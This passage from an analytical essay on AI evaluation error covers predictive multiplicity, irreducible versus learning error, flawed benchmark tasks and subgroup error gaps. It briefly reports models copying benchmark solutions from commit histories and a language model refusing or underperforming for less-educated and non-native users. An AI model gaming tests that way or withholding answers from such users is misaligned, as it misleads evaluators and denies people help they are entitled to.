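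Formatting also explains part of the decline on IFBench. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points below GPT-5.5 under strict marking, but only 0.04 points below when the marking tolerated small differences in format. Whether these differences count as errors depends on the user, because a program that expects an exact format would fail, but a person reading the reply might not notice.

Changing the software around a model or editing its prompt can also alter which tasks it solves. In one experiment in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), editing the prompt changed the result on ten of 42 tasks, fixing six and breaking four. In a separate experiment, rerunning an unchanged prompt changed the result on one task.

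### The same predictions under two measures of error

Suppose two models estimate a person's risk of an event at 0.48 and 0.52, and the event occurs. Their squared errors are nearly equal, at 0.27 and 0.23. But if an agency acts only when the risk is 0.5 or more, it would correctly act using the second model and wrongly fail to act using the first.

With four people, the effect on a variance decomposition becomes visible.

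| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the event occur? | no | yes | yes | no |
| Risk from Model A | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.90 |
| Risk from Model B | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Squared error of A | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.81 |
| Squared error of B | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.81 |
| Decision from A | right | wrong | right | wrong |
| Decision from B | right | right | wrong | wrong |

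Differences between people account for 99.8% of the variation in squared error, and the interaction between person and model accounts for the other 0.2%. For wrong decisions, each accounts for 50%. Both calculations use the same predictions, and the models have the same average on each measure.

Comparisons of squared error across methods, such as the Fragile Families Challenge, test whether another method would have predicted a person's outcome much more accurately, while studies of multiplicity test whether it would have led to a different decision about that person. A family's outcome can be about equally hard to predict with every method, and the family's treatment can still depend on which method the agency uses.

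However, near-ties at a threshold don't explain all the contrary evidence. A shift of 20 points or more in a question's success rate would show up under any reasonable measure of error, and so would the difference between flagging 24 people in 100 and flagging 80. The finding that methods barely matter comes from standard techniques trained on one dataset to predict one outcome, and it doesn't automatically apply to language models that differ in training, prompt or version.

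### Correcting one model with another

Disagreement between accurate models can also help find their errors. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, show that two models which often disagree substantially can't both be the best that the data allow. Their procedure, Reconcile, groups the people for whom Model A predicts a clearly higher risk than Model B, and separately those for whom it predicts a clearly lower one. At least one of these groups must be fairly large. Suppose it contains 10% of the population, and A's predictions for it average 0.7 while B's average 0.4. If the event happens to half of the group, A's average is 0.2 too high and B's is 0.1 too low.

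The procedure then shifts the worse model's predictions for that group by the size of the mistake. Lowering A's predictions by 0.2 reduces its mean squared error over the whole population by the group's share times the square of the shift, or 0.1 × 0.2² = 0.004. The procedure repeats the comparison with the corrected model until the two models' predictions differ by more than a chosen margin ε for less than a chosen fraction α of people. The procedure must end because every correction lowers one model's squared error, which can't fall below zero.

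In the four-group example, the cases that Model A labels positive and Model D labels negative are exactly those in Group 4, where A is always wrong. Reversing A's predictions for these cases gives a model with no errors. No linear model can achieve that, and Roth and colleagues argue that multiplicity persists because developers restrict themselves to one type of model.

The guarantee requires data that neither model trained on, and the number of cases needed grows roughly as 1/(α³ε²). With both α and ε set to 0.1, that is on the order of 100,000 cases, before constants and logarithmic terms. The COMPAS data that Marx and colleagues used covered 5,380 people. But 100,000 is a worst-case figure, and fewer cases seem to be enough in practice. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) tested the procedure on five data sets, including COMPAS,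 and found that it quickly made pairs of models almost identical in their predictions.

Models that agree can still be wrong. Roth and colleagues compare a world in which every day has a 50% chance of rain with one in which God decided in advance, at random, which days would be wet. Records of past rain can't distinguish the two, so forecasters could agree on 50% for every day even if tomorrow's weather were already settled. Similarly, if one model gave a group of defendants a risk of 0.7 and another gave them 0.3, both might end up at 0.5. That would indicate that the data can't separate these defendants, and a judge would still have to decide about each one. The procedure also relies on disagreement between models, so it does little about the errors they share.

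The models still disagree about a fraction α of people. Roth and colleagues suggest sending these cases to a panel of experts or giving each person the more favourable of the two predictions, which is feasible because there are few such cases. People near a decision threshold have less protection. With a margin of 0.05, risks of 0.48 and 0.52 count as agreement, so the procedure leaves them unchanged even though they lead to opposite decisions at a threshold of 0.5. Behzad and colleagues point to an extension by Du and colleagues (2024) that reconciles the decisions as well as the probabilities.

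## Why some cases defeat every system

Every system may miss the same case because the systems lacked information that the answer depends on, or because they had the information but failed to learn how to use it. The case itself may also be faulty, with a wrong answer in the key or a test that rejects correct work. These causes look the same in a table of errors, but a better system would help only with the failure to learn.

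### Irreducible error and learning error

Lundberg and colleagues separate missing information from failed learning with a standard result in statistics. They call people observationally identical if they share the same value on every feature, where a feature is anything recorded about them before the prediction. A method can't tell such people apart, so its best prediction for all of them is their average outcome. The expected error of any method then splits in two:

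E[(Y − f̂(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f̂(X) − E(Y | X))²]

Here Y is the outcome, X is the set of features, f̂(X) is the prediction, and E(Y | X) is the average outcome among everyone in the population with those features. The term E[Var(Y | X)] is the irreducible error, which measures how far people's outcomes spread around the average for people with the same features. The prediction doesn't appear in this term, so no change of method can affect it. The other term is the learning error, the squared distance between the prediction and E(Y | X).

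Suppose only four children in the population gave a certain set of survey answers at age nine, and their average GPA at 15 was 2.5. A system trained on too few similar families predicts 2.9 for all four.

| | GPA | Squared error if the system predicts 2.9 | Squared error if it predicts 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child 1 | 1.5 | 1.96 | 1.00 |
| Child 2 | 2.5 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Child 3 | 3.0 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
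| Child 4 | 3.0 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Average | 2.5 | 0.535 | 0.375 |

The irreducible error is 0.375, and the learning error is 0.4² = 0.16. The total error splits into these two parts only on average. The system does better than the ideal rule for Children 3 and 4 because its error happens to move its predictions closer to their actual outcomes, so one accurate prediction is weak evidence that a system has learned well.

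Even the ideal rule misses Child 1 badly, by 1.4 points. But if all four children had a GPA of 1.5, the ideal prediction would be 1.5, and a system that predicted 2.9 would miss Child 1 by the same amount through learning error alone. In both situations, the table of errors would list 1.96, the square of 1.4, for Child 1. Different systems can also share a learning error if they train on the same data.

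### Interviews with 40 families

Nobody knows E(Y | X) for a child described by 12,942 features, so the Fragile Families Challenge could not measure the two parts. Lundberg and colleagues turned to interviews instead. A team of 16 researchers held 114 interviews with 73 people in 40 families, focusing on the child's GPA at 15. They chose the families using predictions from the Challenge's best GPA entry, which had an R² of 0.19. They picked many children whose grades were far above or below the prediction, and some whose grades were close to it. None of the children came from the training data.

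Two researchers attended each interview. One led it without knowing the child's grades, and the other, who knew them, asked follow-up questions at the end.

Lundberg and colleagues use the term "consequential intervening events" for events that affected a child's outcome but happened after the survey at age nine, so the survey could not have recorded them. A girl they call Bella had a settled childhood, but after the survey her father died unexpectedly. Her mother became depressed, and Bella began to struggle at school. Charles attended school online and usually worked in the dining room, where his parents could see him. In the one term that counted for the study, he worked in the basement and often played video games. His GPA was 1.75, against a prediction of 3.15, and it recovered once his mother moved him back upstairs.

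Other relevant facts existed by age nine, but the survey either missed them or recorded them too coarsely. Lola's mother was involved in illegal activities for a time, and an elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school each morning. Her grandparents provided an address that let her enrol in a better school. No survey question covered this help, and her GPA was 3.75, well above the predicted 3.04. When Hennessey was asked at nine how close she felt to her mother, she chose the lowest of four answers, "not very close". In the interview, she described physical fights and said her mother sometimes called the police. Her predicted GPA was 2.71, and her actual GPA was 1.25.

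Lundberg and colleagues class all of this as irreducible error. They base their account of learning error more on arithmetic than on the interviews. Even if every feature had only two values, there would be 2^12,942 possible combinations, far more than the number of people who have ever lived, so a method cannot average over a group of identical children. If an expert cut the list to 1,000 features and allowed only pairs of them to interact, there would still be 500,500 parameters to estimate from 2,121 training families.

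Recording more about each child would not necessarily solve the problem. One boy's landlord had built a gym in the basement so that he could pursue his interest in fitness, and a wealthy family in a different state mentored another child. Including features like these might lower the irreducible error, but they are so rare that a method would find few examples to learn from, and the learning error could rise. Adding families lowers the learning error but leaves the irreducible error unchanged.

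The stories show that these sources of error exist, but not how much error each one causes. The lead interviewers didn't know the grades, but the families did, and people tend to look for reasons once they know how things turned out. Many children lose a parent and keep their grades up. The prediction error for Hennessey may also be partly learning error, since the average GPA of children with her survey answers could be well below 2.71. Lundberg and colleagues don't estimate how much of the error is learning error, and they call for studies that would.

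I think the most informative result is that the interviews revealed no small set of extra questions that would have greatly improved the predictions. If the badly predicted children had had one important thing in common, as Garip suspected, 40 life histories would have been a good place to find it.

### Irreducible relative to what

Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, object that whether error is irreducible depends on the information supplied. An outcome that is hard to predict from one set of features may be easy to predict from another. They use "aleatoric error" only for the error that would remain with perfect features, a perfectly measured outcome and the true function connecting the two. The rest is epistemic error, which comes from a lack of knowledge. They attribute it to poor approximation by the model, imperfect measurement of the features and imperfect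 measurement of the outcome. They argue that because nobody can measure aleatoric error, nobody can know how close a prediction is to its limit.

The two papers hardly conflict on the formal point. Lundberg and colleagues define irreducible error for a fixed task and state that changing the task can reduce it. The papers differ mostly in how they label errors. Lola's neighbour and Hennessey's coarse answer count as irreducible error for Lundberg and colleagues but as epistemic error for Yan and Rahal. Bella's case is less clear, because it depends on whether perfect information at age nine would have included some sign of her father's death.

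Yan and Rahal reasonably worry that the word "irreducible" will lead readers to think that better predictions, and policies based on them, are hopeless. But the narrower definition has a practical advantage, because researchers can estimate irreducible error wherever enough people share the same features, whereas aleatoric error in the strict sense by definition cannot be estimated.

Yan and Rahal think that life trajectories may one day be trivial to predict, and they point to administrative records and children's autobiographical essays as promising data. Lundberg and colleagues instead speculate that low accuracy will remain normal for predictions from long-running surveys, except where the time horizon is very short or a simple pattern links past to future, such as when an earlier value of the outcome predicts the later one well. So far, the modest results of PreFer, which used national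 registers, fit the view of Lundberg and colleagues better.

*Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), a review, goes further than either paper, claiming that the Challenge revealed "structural constraints" on predicting lives. It bases this on two findings, that complex models barely beat simple ones and that models gave similar probabilities to families with and without an event. Both would also occur if every team had too few families to learn from.

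### Faulty cases

Charles's low GPA was accurate but unrepresentative, and his average over several terms would have been closer to the prediction. But in a benchmark, the recorded answer can be wrong.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks taken from resolved issues in open-source projects. A system receives the issue description and the code, and passes if its change satisfies tests it can't see. Three software engineers reviewed each task before OpenAI accepted it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later review of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each of these tasks, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%).

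The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the 138 tasks, was tests that only one particular implementation can pass. In one task, the tests import a function called get_annotation, a name the description doesn't mention, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests check for things the description leaves out. For example, one description covers a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests come from a change that fixed three bugs.

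When a test requires a function name that the task doesn't provide, the test writers have introduced irreducible error that they could have avoided. A system that remembers the original fix can still supply the name. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and in at least one of them its written reasoning referred to a detail from a later release of the software. Solving a faulty case may therefore indicate that the answer was in the system's training data.

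OpenAI recommended another test, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. It withdrew the recommendation in July 2026, when it published *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks. After AI agents investigated them under a researcher's supervision, the researcher judged 200 to be broken. A separate group of engineers, five to a task, judged 249 to be broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the whole set, estimates that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable.

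Models can pass some broken tasks. The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken and the best model failed only 19.7% of all tasks, it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some tests are so lax that they accept an incomplete fix. Some models had also copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. The rating firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because of this copying.

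Careful checking in advance doesn't prevent these errors. FrontierMath is a collection of several hundred very hard mathematics problems that experts wrote and other experts reviewed. Epoch AI, which runs it, once estimated from second reviews that about one problem in 20 needed correction. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI released a corrected version in June. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that 42% of the problems had errors, and that Epoch AI repaired 135 of these flawed problems and removed 12.

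### Why failures attract faulty cases

In the earlier example of a test with five wrong answers in its key, those questions made up more of the joint failures as the models improved. More generally, if no system can pass a faulty case, then

share of faulty cases among universal failures = q / (q + (1 − q)h)

where q is the share of faulty cases in the whole test and h is the share of sound cases that every system fails. With q at 5%, the faulty share is 21% when h is 20%, and 84% when h is 1%. Adding more systems lowers h, just as better systems do.

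OpenAI's 59.4% rate of flawed tasks applies only to the tasks it audited, not to all of SWE-bench Verified. If the 362 tasks outside the audit were all sound, the rate for the full set would be 16%. It is probably somewhat higher, since a model can pass a task whose tests are flawed.

### Hard cases that later fell

FrontierMath's hardest level, Tier 4, launched in July 2025 with 50 research-level problems, and the best model solved about 5% of them. GPT-5 Pro later solved six, or 13% of the problems that Epoch AI keeps private (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*). In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of 48, including four that no model had solved before (The Decoder, *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*). GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38% and solved one more problem that no earlier model had solved (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*).

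In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra came close to a perfect score on the corrected set. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the result as 98%, while *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on OpenAI's figures by the consultancy noze, gives 97.6%, which would correspond to 40 of the 41 private problems. Within days, Astra had also solved the one remaining problem that no AI had solved, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI.

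Within 14 months of July 2025, AI had solved every previously unsolved problem that survived the correction.

The correction explains only part of the rise. Epoch AI repaired 12 of the original 50 problems and removed seven, so a perfect mathematician might have scored as little as 62% on the old set. But 31 problems needed no change, and the best model at launch can have solved no more than two or three of those. About two in five of the 47 or so problems it failed contained an error, which is close to the rate for the whole tier, as the formula predicts when h is near 100%.

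Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) estimated how many problems in Tiers 1 to 3, the easier levels, models could solve at the time. GPT-5 solved 29% of the problems in a single run and 46% at least once in 32 runs. All the models together had solved 57% at least once, and Epoch AI guessed that this figure would stay below 70% even with unlimited runs. It also gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten unsolved problems, and GPT-5 solved none of them.

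Epoch AI limited the claim to the models of the day and explained why even 132 failures prove little. If a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it succeeds on average once in 1,024 attempts. It would need about 709 attempts for a 50% chance of at least one success, and 132 attempts give it only a 12% chance.

Epoch AI also allowed for errors in 10% of the problems, but the later correction affected 43% of Tiers 1 to 3. Many of the problems that seemed too hard for the models must have been faulty. Since 57% had been solved, nearly every unsolved problem could have been faulty, but that is unlikely because some of the errors were probably minor enough for a model to match the answer key anyway.

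We shouldn't expect life outcomes to become predictable in the same way. The answer to a sound mathematics problem follows from its statement, so its irreducible error is zero and any failure is a learning error, if that term also covers too little time to think. A child's survey answers at nine don't determine her grades at 15, so a far better system could remove all the learning error from the Fragile Families predictions and still get Bella's grades wrong.

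Some mathematical problems still defeat almost every system. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, gave five AI systems 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026, with a budget of $300 for each problem. Astra resolved 3% of them, and the other four systems resolved none. A system has to produce a proof or disproof that the proof checker Lean accepts, so there is no answer key that could be wrong, but a conjecture could still be badly translated into Lean. Some of the conjectures may have neither a proof nor a disproof, but failed attempts can't establish that.

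### Telling the causes apart

The useful evidence comes from changing one thing at a time and running the systems again.

| What changes | If systems now succeed | If they still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Experts repair the question, the key or the tests | The case was faulty | The experts may have missed another flaw |
| The number of attempts | The case was within reach, but the system was unreliable | The chance of success is small, though perhaps not zero |
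| The information supplied | The systems had lacked information | The new information may be irrelevant, or too hard to use |
| The method or the number of training cases | The cause was learning error | Irreducible error is more likely, but a better method may exist |

Two FrontierMath results are examples of how added information may help a model solve problems that others haven't. ChatGPT Agent solved 14 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 that no other model had, and it was the only one with web search, although the comparison isn't perfectly clean because the systems differed in other ways too. GPT-5.4 Pro was the first to solve one Tier 4 problem, apparently because it found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the work, according to an Epoch AI analysis quoted in longform.social's *GPT 5.4 solves previously unsolved math problem* (2026).

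For predictions about people, Yan and Rahal recommend adding and removing features across many tasks to see how quickly each kind of error shrinks. When many people share the same features, researchers can also measure irreducible error directly. If 100 families gave the same answers to four questions and their children's GPAs have a variance of 0.4, any method that uses only those four answers will have an expected mean squared error of about 0.4 or more for such families. No such group exists when all 12,942 features are included. The best GPA entry left 81% of the variance unexplained, so at most about 81% is irreducible, but the Challenge does not establish a lower limit.

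An audit that covers only failed cases will miss faulty cases that systems pass. For 9.4% of all tasks in SWE-bench Pro, the engineers most often chose tests that check too little as the main fault, more than twice the share that the agents found. Adding a random sample of solved cases would help catch these faults and would show how much of the fault rate among the failures is due to selection.

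## Errors that concentrate on subgroups

Some weaknesses affect every case of a certain kind, unlike a wrong answer in the answer key, which affects only one. A speech recogniser trained on few Scottish voices will probably make more mistakes on Scottish speakers in general. A subgroup gap is the difference between the average error inside a subgroup and the average error outside it. Because it compares averages, it doesn't show which members of the subgroup are affected, or how many of the system's errors are outside the subgroup.

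### A tenth of the people and a third of the errors

Suppose a system judges 1,000 people. It misjudges 20 of the 100 people in one group and 45 of the other 900, so the error rates are 20% and 5%. The smaller group makes up 10% of the people but accounts for 20 of the 65 errors, or 31%.

Group membership still poorly predicts whom the system misjudges. With an average error rate of 0.065, the variance in whether a person is misjudged is 0.065 × 0.935 = 0.0608. The variance between the two groups is the product of their shares and the squared gap between their error rates, or 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.15² = 0.0020. Membership therefore explains 3.3% of the variation in who is misjudged.

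The 31% is the fraction of errors that fall within the group, which matters to anyone asking whether the group bears more than its share. It also helps show what a repair would achieve, since lowering the group's error rate to 5% would remove 15 of the 65 errors. The 3.3% measures how well group membership predicts errors. The system judged 80 of the group's 100 members correctly, and an auditor who rechecked all 100 would still miss the 45 errors outside the group. The figures differ so much because errors are uncommon both inside and outside the group, so most of the variation is between people with the same label.

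Neither figure shows whether the errors keep falling on the same people. The table compares two systems that both fit the example.

| | Errors fall at random within each group | The same 65 people fail every time |
|---|---|---|
| Group's share of all errors | 31% | 31% |
| Variation in single results explained by membership | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Variation in people's long-run error rates explained by membership | 100% | 3.3% |
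| Share of errors on the worst 6.5% of people, over many runs | 20% | 100% |

With the first system, a person's risk of an error depends only on their group. The second system always makes its errors on the same 65 people, and group membership only weakly predicts who they are.

### Faces and voices

In 2017, Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ sold software that classified a photographed face as male or female. Lighter-skinned people made up about 80% and 86% of two existing sets of test photographs. For *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) therefore built a more balanced set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist assigned each person a skin type on a six-point scale, which the researchers grouped into lighter and darker.

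| Error rate | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |
| Share of portraits | 21.3% | 25.0% | 23.3% | 30.3% | 100% |

(The published rates for Face++ don't quite add up, since the four groups average 9.2%.)

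Darker-skinned women appeared in about a fifth of the portraits but accounted for 61% to about 72% of the errors, depending on the system. Even so, the four groups explain only about 15% of the variation in IBM's errors and 10% in Microsoft's. IBM's software classified about two-thirds of the darker-skinned women correctly, and these results don't show how those women differed from the ones it misclassified.

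Buolamwini and Gebru checked whether poor photographs could have produced the gap, because the African portraits tended to have lower resolution and more varied poses. In the South African portraits, which were of good quality and included both lighter- and darker-skinned people, every error by Microsoft's software was on a darker-skinned woman. The researchers also note that skin tone may not be the full cause, since it may go along with facial shapes or styles of presenting gender that were rare in the training data.

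Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, tested speech recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. They matched 2,141 snippets from each group by age, gender and length, and measured the word error rate:

word error rate = (words substituted + words deleted + words inserted) / words spoken

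The average error rate was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers, and all five systems had a gap of similar size. The gap was much wider among the worst transcripts. If a transcript with an error rate above 0.5 is considered unusable, 23% of the Black speakers' snippets had unusable transcripts, about fourteen times the 1.6% for white speakers.

To find the cause, the researchers compared 206 identical short phrases spoken by Black and white speakers of the same gender and similar age. The error rates still differed by a factor of about two, which suggests that the cause is pronunciation and rhythm rather than vocabulary or grammar. The gap probably arose because developers had trained the systems on too little audio from Black speakers.

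Race was also only a rough guide to which speakers had high error rates. Among Black speakers, the median error rate was 0.38 in Princeville, a rural town in North Carolina, but 0.20 in Rochester, New York, close to the 0.18 among white speakers in Sacramento. In a sample of snippets, the Rochester speakers used the fewest features of African American Vernacular English, and snippets with more of these features had higher error rates. Some of the gap between Black and white speakers may be regional, since all the white speakers lived in California and all the Black speakers in the eastern United States.

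### A subgroup without a label

Both studies compared groups the researchers had chosen in advance. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) looked at failures in groups nobody had recorded.

One of their examples is a model that detects collapsed lungs, trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed the collapsed lungs it had missed and found that many had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. The researchers then labelled the test images by whether a drain was visible. The model's AUC, or ranking accuracy, was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

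The model had apparently learned to detect the drains used to treat collapsed lungs as well as the collapse itself. About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test images had a drain, so the model's overall score mostly reflected its performance on patients whom doctors were already treating. It did worst on untreated patients, whose lives may depend on a diagnosis.

A second model, which detected hip fractures, had no such shortcut but still did worse on subtle cases. It found 98.1% of 643 fractures but only 90% of the 38 that a radiologist classed as subtle. Subtle fractures were 6% of the total but about four of the 12 that the model missed.

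### Whether the gaps have closed

Some gaps have narrowed after developers worked on them, but recent tests still find large ones. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) recounts that the companies named in *Gender Shades* updated their software and substantially reduced the differences, especially for darker-skinned women. *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification* (2023) describes training one speech recogniser further on audio selected with the help of a dialect classifier. This reduced the recogniser's relative disparity against African American English by 38.9%.

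It is less clear that building larger models is enough to close the gaps. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran 16 speech recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of English recordings. In each set, they compared a standard US or British accent with the accent that had the highest average error rate. The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points for Irish English to 26 for Vietnamese English. The gap shrank significantly over time in only two sets, and in one of those it widened again in the newest releases.

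The "two out of eight" result is weaker evidence of stagnation than it seems. With 16 systems, the correlation between release date and gap must reach about 0.5 to be statistically significant, so a moderate decline could easily go undetected. The sequence also mixes products with different purposes. Meta's MMS, for example, was designed to cover more than 1,000 languages. The largest setback, a rise of 65 points in one accent's error rate, occurred between a version of OpenAI's Whisper and MMS, the next system in the list, so someone who kept using Whisper would not have experienced it.

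The study shows that a newer recogniser can be much worse for a minority accent. The developers' own tests might not reveal this, since only 12 of the 61 benchmark evaluations in their technical reports covered a range of accents.

Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, tested nine recognisers on recordings of Americans who all read from the same set of sentences. Black speakers had the highest error rate with every one. But whether the gap had narrowed depends on how one measures it:

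| | Black speakers | Group with the lowest error rate | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec2-large, an older design | 41.6% | 26.3% | 15.3 points | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, a recent design | 8.5% | 2.8% | 5.7 points | 3.0 |

The newer system has a far lower error rate for every group, and the gap between groups is much smaller in percentage points, but the ratio between their error rates has almost doubled. Comparing only the ratios would favour the older system, which is worse for every group. Ginjala and colleagues therefore recommend reporting each group's error rate together with the relative gap.

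They also found that, on a second set of recordings, the overall error rate fell from 16.6% with the smallest of three Whisper models to 11.0% with the largest, while the rate for Indian-accented speakers rose from 17.6% to 19.0%. The largest model inserted words that nobody had said, and 43% of these insertions were repetition loops, in which it repeated the same words many times. One loop can add many errors to a single recording, so a small number of recordings may account for part of this subgroup's gap.

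Very large gaps also persist in systems already in use. The UK's National Physical Laboratory tested the face-matching software that police use to search a national database. At a lower setting, the false match rate was 0.04% for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people, according to Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*. *Urgent clarity sought over racial bias in UK police facial recognition technology* adds that the rate was 0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women. If those two groups together produce the 5.5%, women accounted for about 97% of the false matches among Black people, a disparity that results broken down only by race would not show.

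The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, complained that nobody had told it about the bias earlier (*Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report*, 2025). According to a press report copied in the AI Incident Database, the Home Office has since bought new software with "no statistically significant" bias. That phrase means little without the number of searches. If a test ran 500 searches per group and found one false match in one group and five in another, the fivefold difference would not be significant at the 5% level.

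Error rates can also differ between users who ask the same question. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, asked three language models 1,817 multiple-choice questions, adding short biographies of the supposed user. The questions were the same for every kind of user, so differences in difficulty can't explain the gaps. On questions about common misconceptions, all three models were significantly less accurate for users described as less educated or as non-native speakers of English. Claude 3 Opus refused to answer less-educated foreign users almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. The biographies were partly caricatures and the models are several generations old, so the figures are evidence that such gaps can occur, but not an estimate of their present size.

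### Searching for groups nobody recorded

Evaluators usually sort test cases into subgroups using the information they have, such as age or sex. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that in medical imaging, the failures that matter to doctors don't always match these subgroups. Automated methods search the images themselves for groups.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used a simple clustering method. A neural network turns each image into a long list of numbers before it gives an answer, and images that it processes similarly get similar lists. Their program sorted all the test images with the same diagnosis into two to five clusters with similar lists. It then looked for a pair of large clusters with very different error rates and passed them to a person, who had to work out what the images in each cluster had in common.

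For collapsed lungs, the search again linked errors to missing drains. Only 17% of images in the high-error cluster had a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error one. The search failed on a set of bone and joint X-rays, where the researchers already knew the model did badly on degenerative joint disease. That condition made up 12% of one cluster and 8% of the other, a difference too small to reveal the problem.

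A failed search is therefore poor evidence that no weak subgroup exists. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) gives one reason. Training encourages a network to ignore irrelevant differences, such as the settings of the X-ray machine. If the network's internal numbers no longer contain information about those settings, clustering the numbers can't reveal that the errors depend on the settings.

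### Groups that overlap

A model can be right on average for each of the many groups a person belongs to and still be wrong for everyone. Suppose a model predicts a 30% risk of an illness for every patient, and the four groups in the middle of this table are equally large.

| Share who fall ill | Younger | Older | Both ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| Women | 40% | 20% | 30% |
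| Both sexes | 30% | 30% | 30% |

The prediction is correct on average for men, women, younger patients and older patients, but it is off by ten points for each of the four combinations of sex and age, such as younger men.

In 2018, Hébert-Johnson, Kim, Reingold and Rothblum proposed a requirement for such situations, called multicalibration. The developer chooses a collection C of groups, which may overlap, and requires that

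|E[Y | f(X) = v, X ∈ S] − v| ≤ α for every group S in C and every predicted value v

Here Y is 1 if the event occurs and 0 otherwise, f(X) is the predicted risk, and α is a small tolerance. For example, if some members of a listed group receive a prediction of 30%, close to 30% of those members must experience the event. The requirement usually exempts combinations of group and prediction that contain too few people to check.

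The training procedure works like Reconcile, except that it looks for a group and a predicted value that violate the condition, rather than for a disagreement between two models. In the example, it would change nothing if C contained only the two sexes and the two age bands, but it would correct every prediction by ten points if C also contained their four combinations. The guarantee covers only the groups in C, so it doesn't protect a group like the patients without chest drains unless someone has found a way to describe that group.

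Multicalibration also doesn't make error rates equal. Suppose everyone in one group has a true risk of 50%, while half of a second group has a risk of 10% and the other half 90%. A model that predicts all of these risks correctly satisfies multicalibration for both groups. If it must turn these predictions into yes-or-no decisions, it will misclassify half of the first group and a tenth of the second.

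### A hundred groups at the 5% level

The number of possible groups grows quickly as features are combined. Twenty yes-or-no features define 40 groups by a single feature, 760 by a pair and 9,120 by a combination of three. The more groups an evaluator tests, the more of them will appear to have high error rates by chance.

Suppose an evaluator tests 100 groups, and the system's true error rate is the same in all of them. Each test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so the evaluator should expect 100 × 0.05 = 5 false alarms. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 99.4%. Overlap between the groups changes that chance, but the expected number is still five.

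The observed error rate of the worst-looking group is especially misleading. With 50 cases in each group and a true error rate of 10% everywhere, the worst of 100 groups will typically have an observed rate of about 22%. An automated search that selects the clusters with the largest difference in errors will likewise return a "high-error" cluster even when every cluster has the same true error rate.

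The usual correction is to divide the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests, which makes real problems harder to detect. In a group of 50 cases with an expected error rate of 10%, ten errors are enough to flag the group in a single test, but 14 are needed when there are 100 tests. If the group's true error rate is 20%, the evaluator has a 56% chance of detecting the problem with one test and an 11% chance with 100. With 200 cases per group, the chance with 100 tests rises to roughly 80%, but 100 separate groups of that size would require 20,000 cases.

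A less demanding safeguard is for the evaluator to search one part of the data freely, then test only the suspicious groups on another part. Of the five false alarms, an average of 0.25 would survive a second test at the 5% level.

### A few named groups or many individual failures

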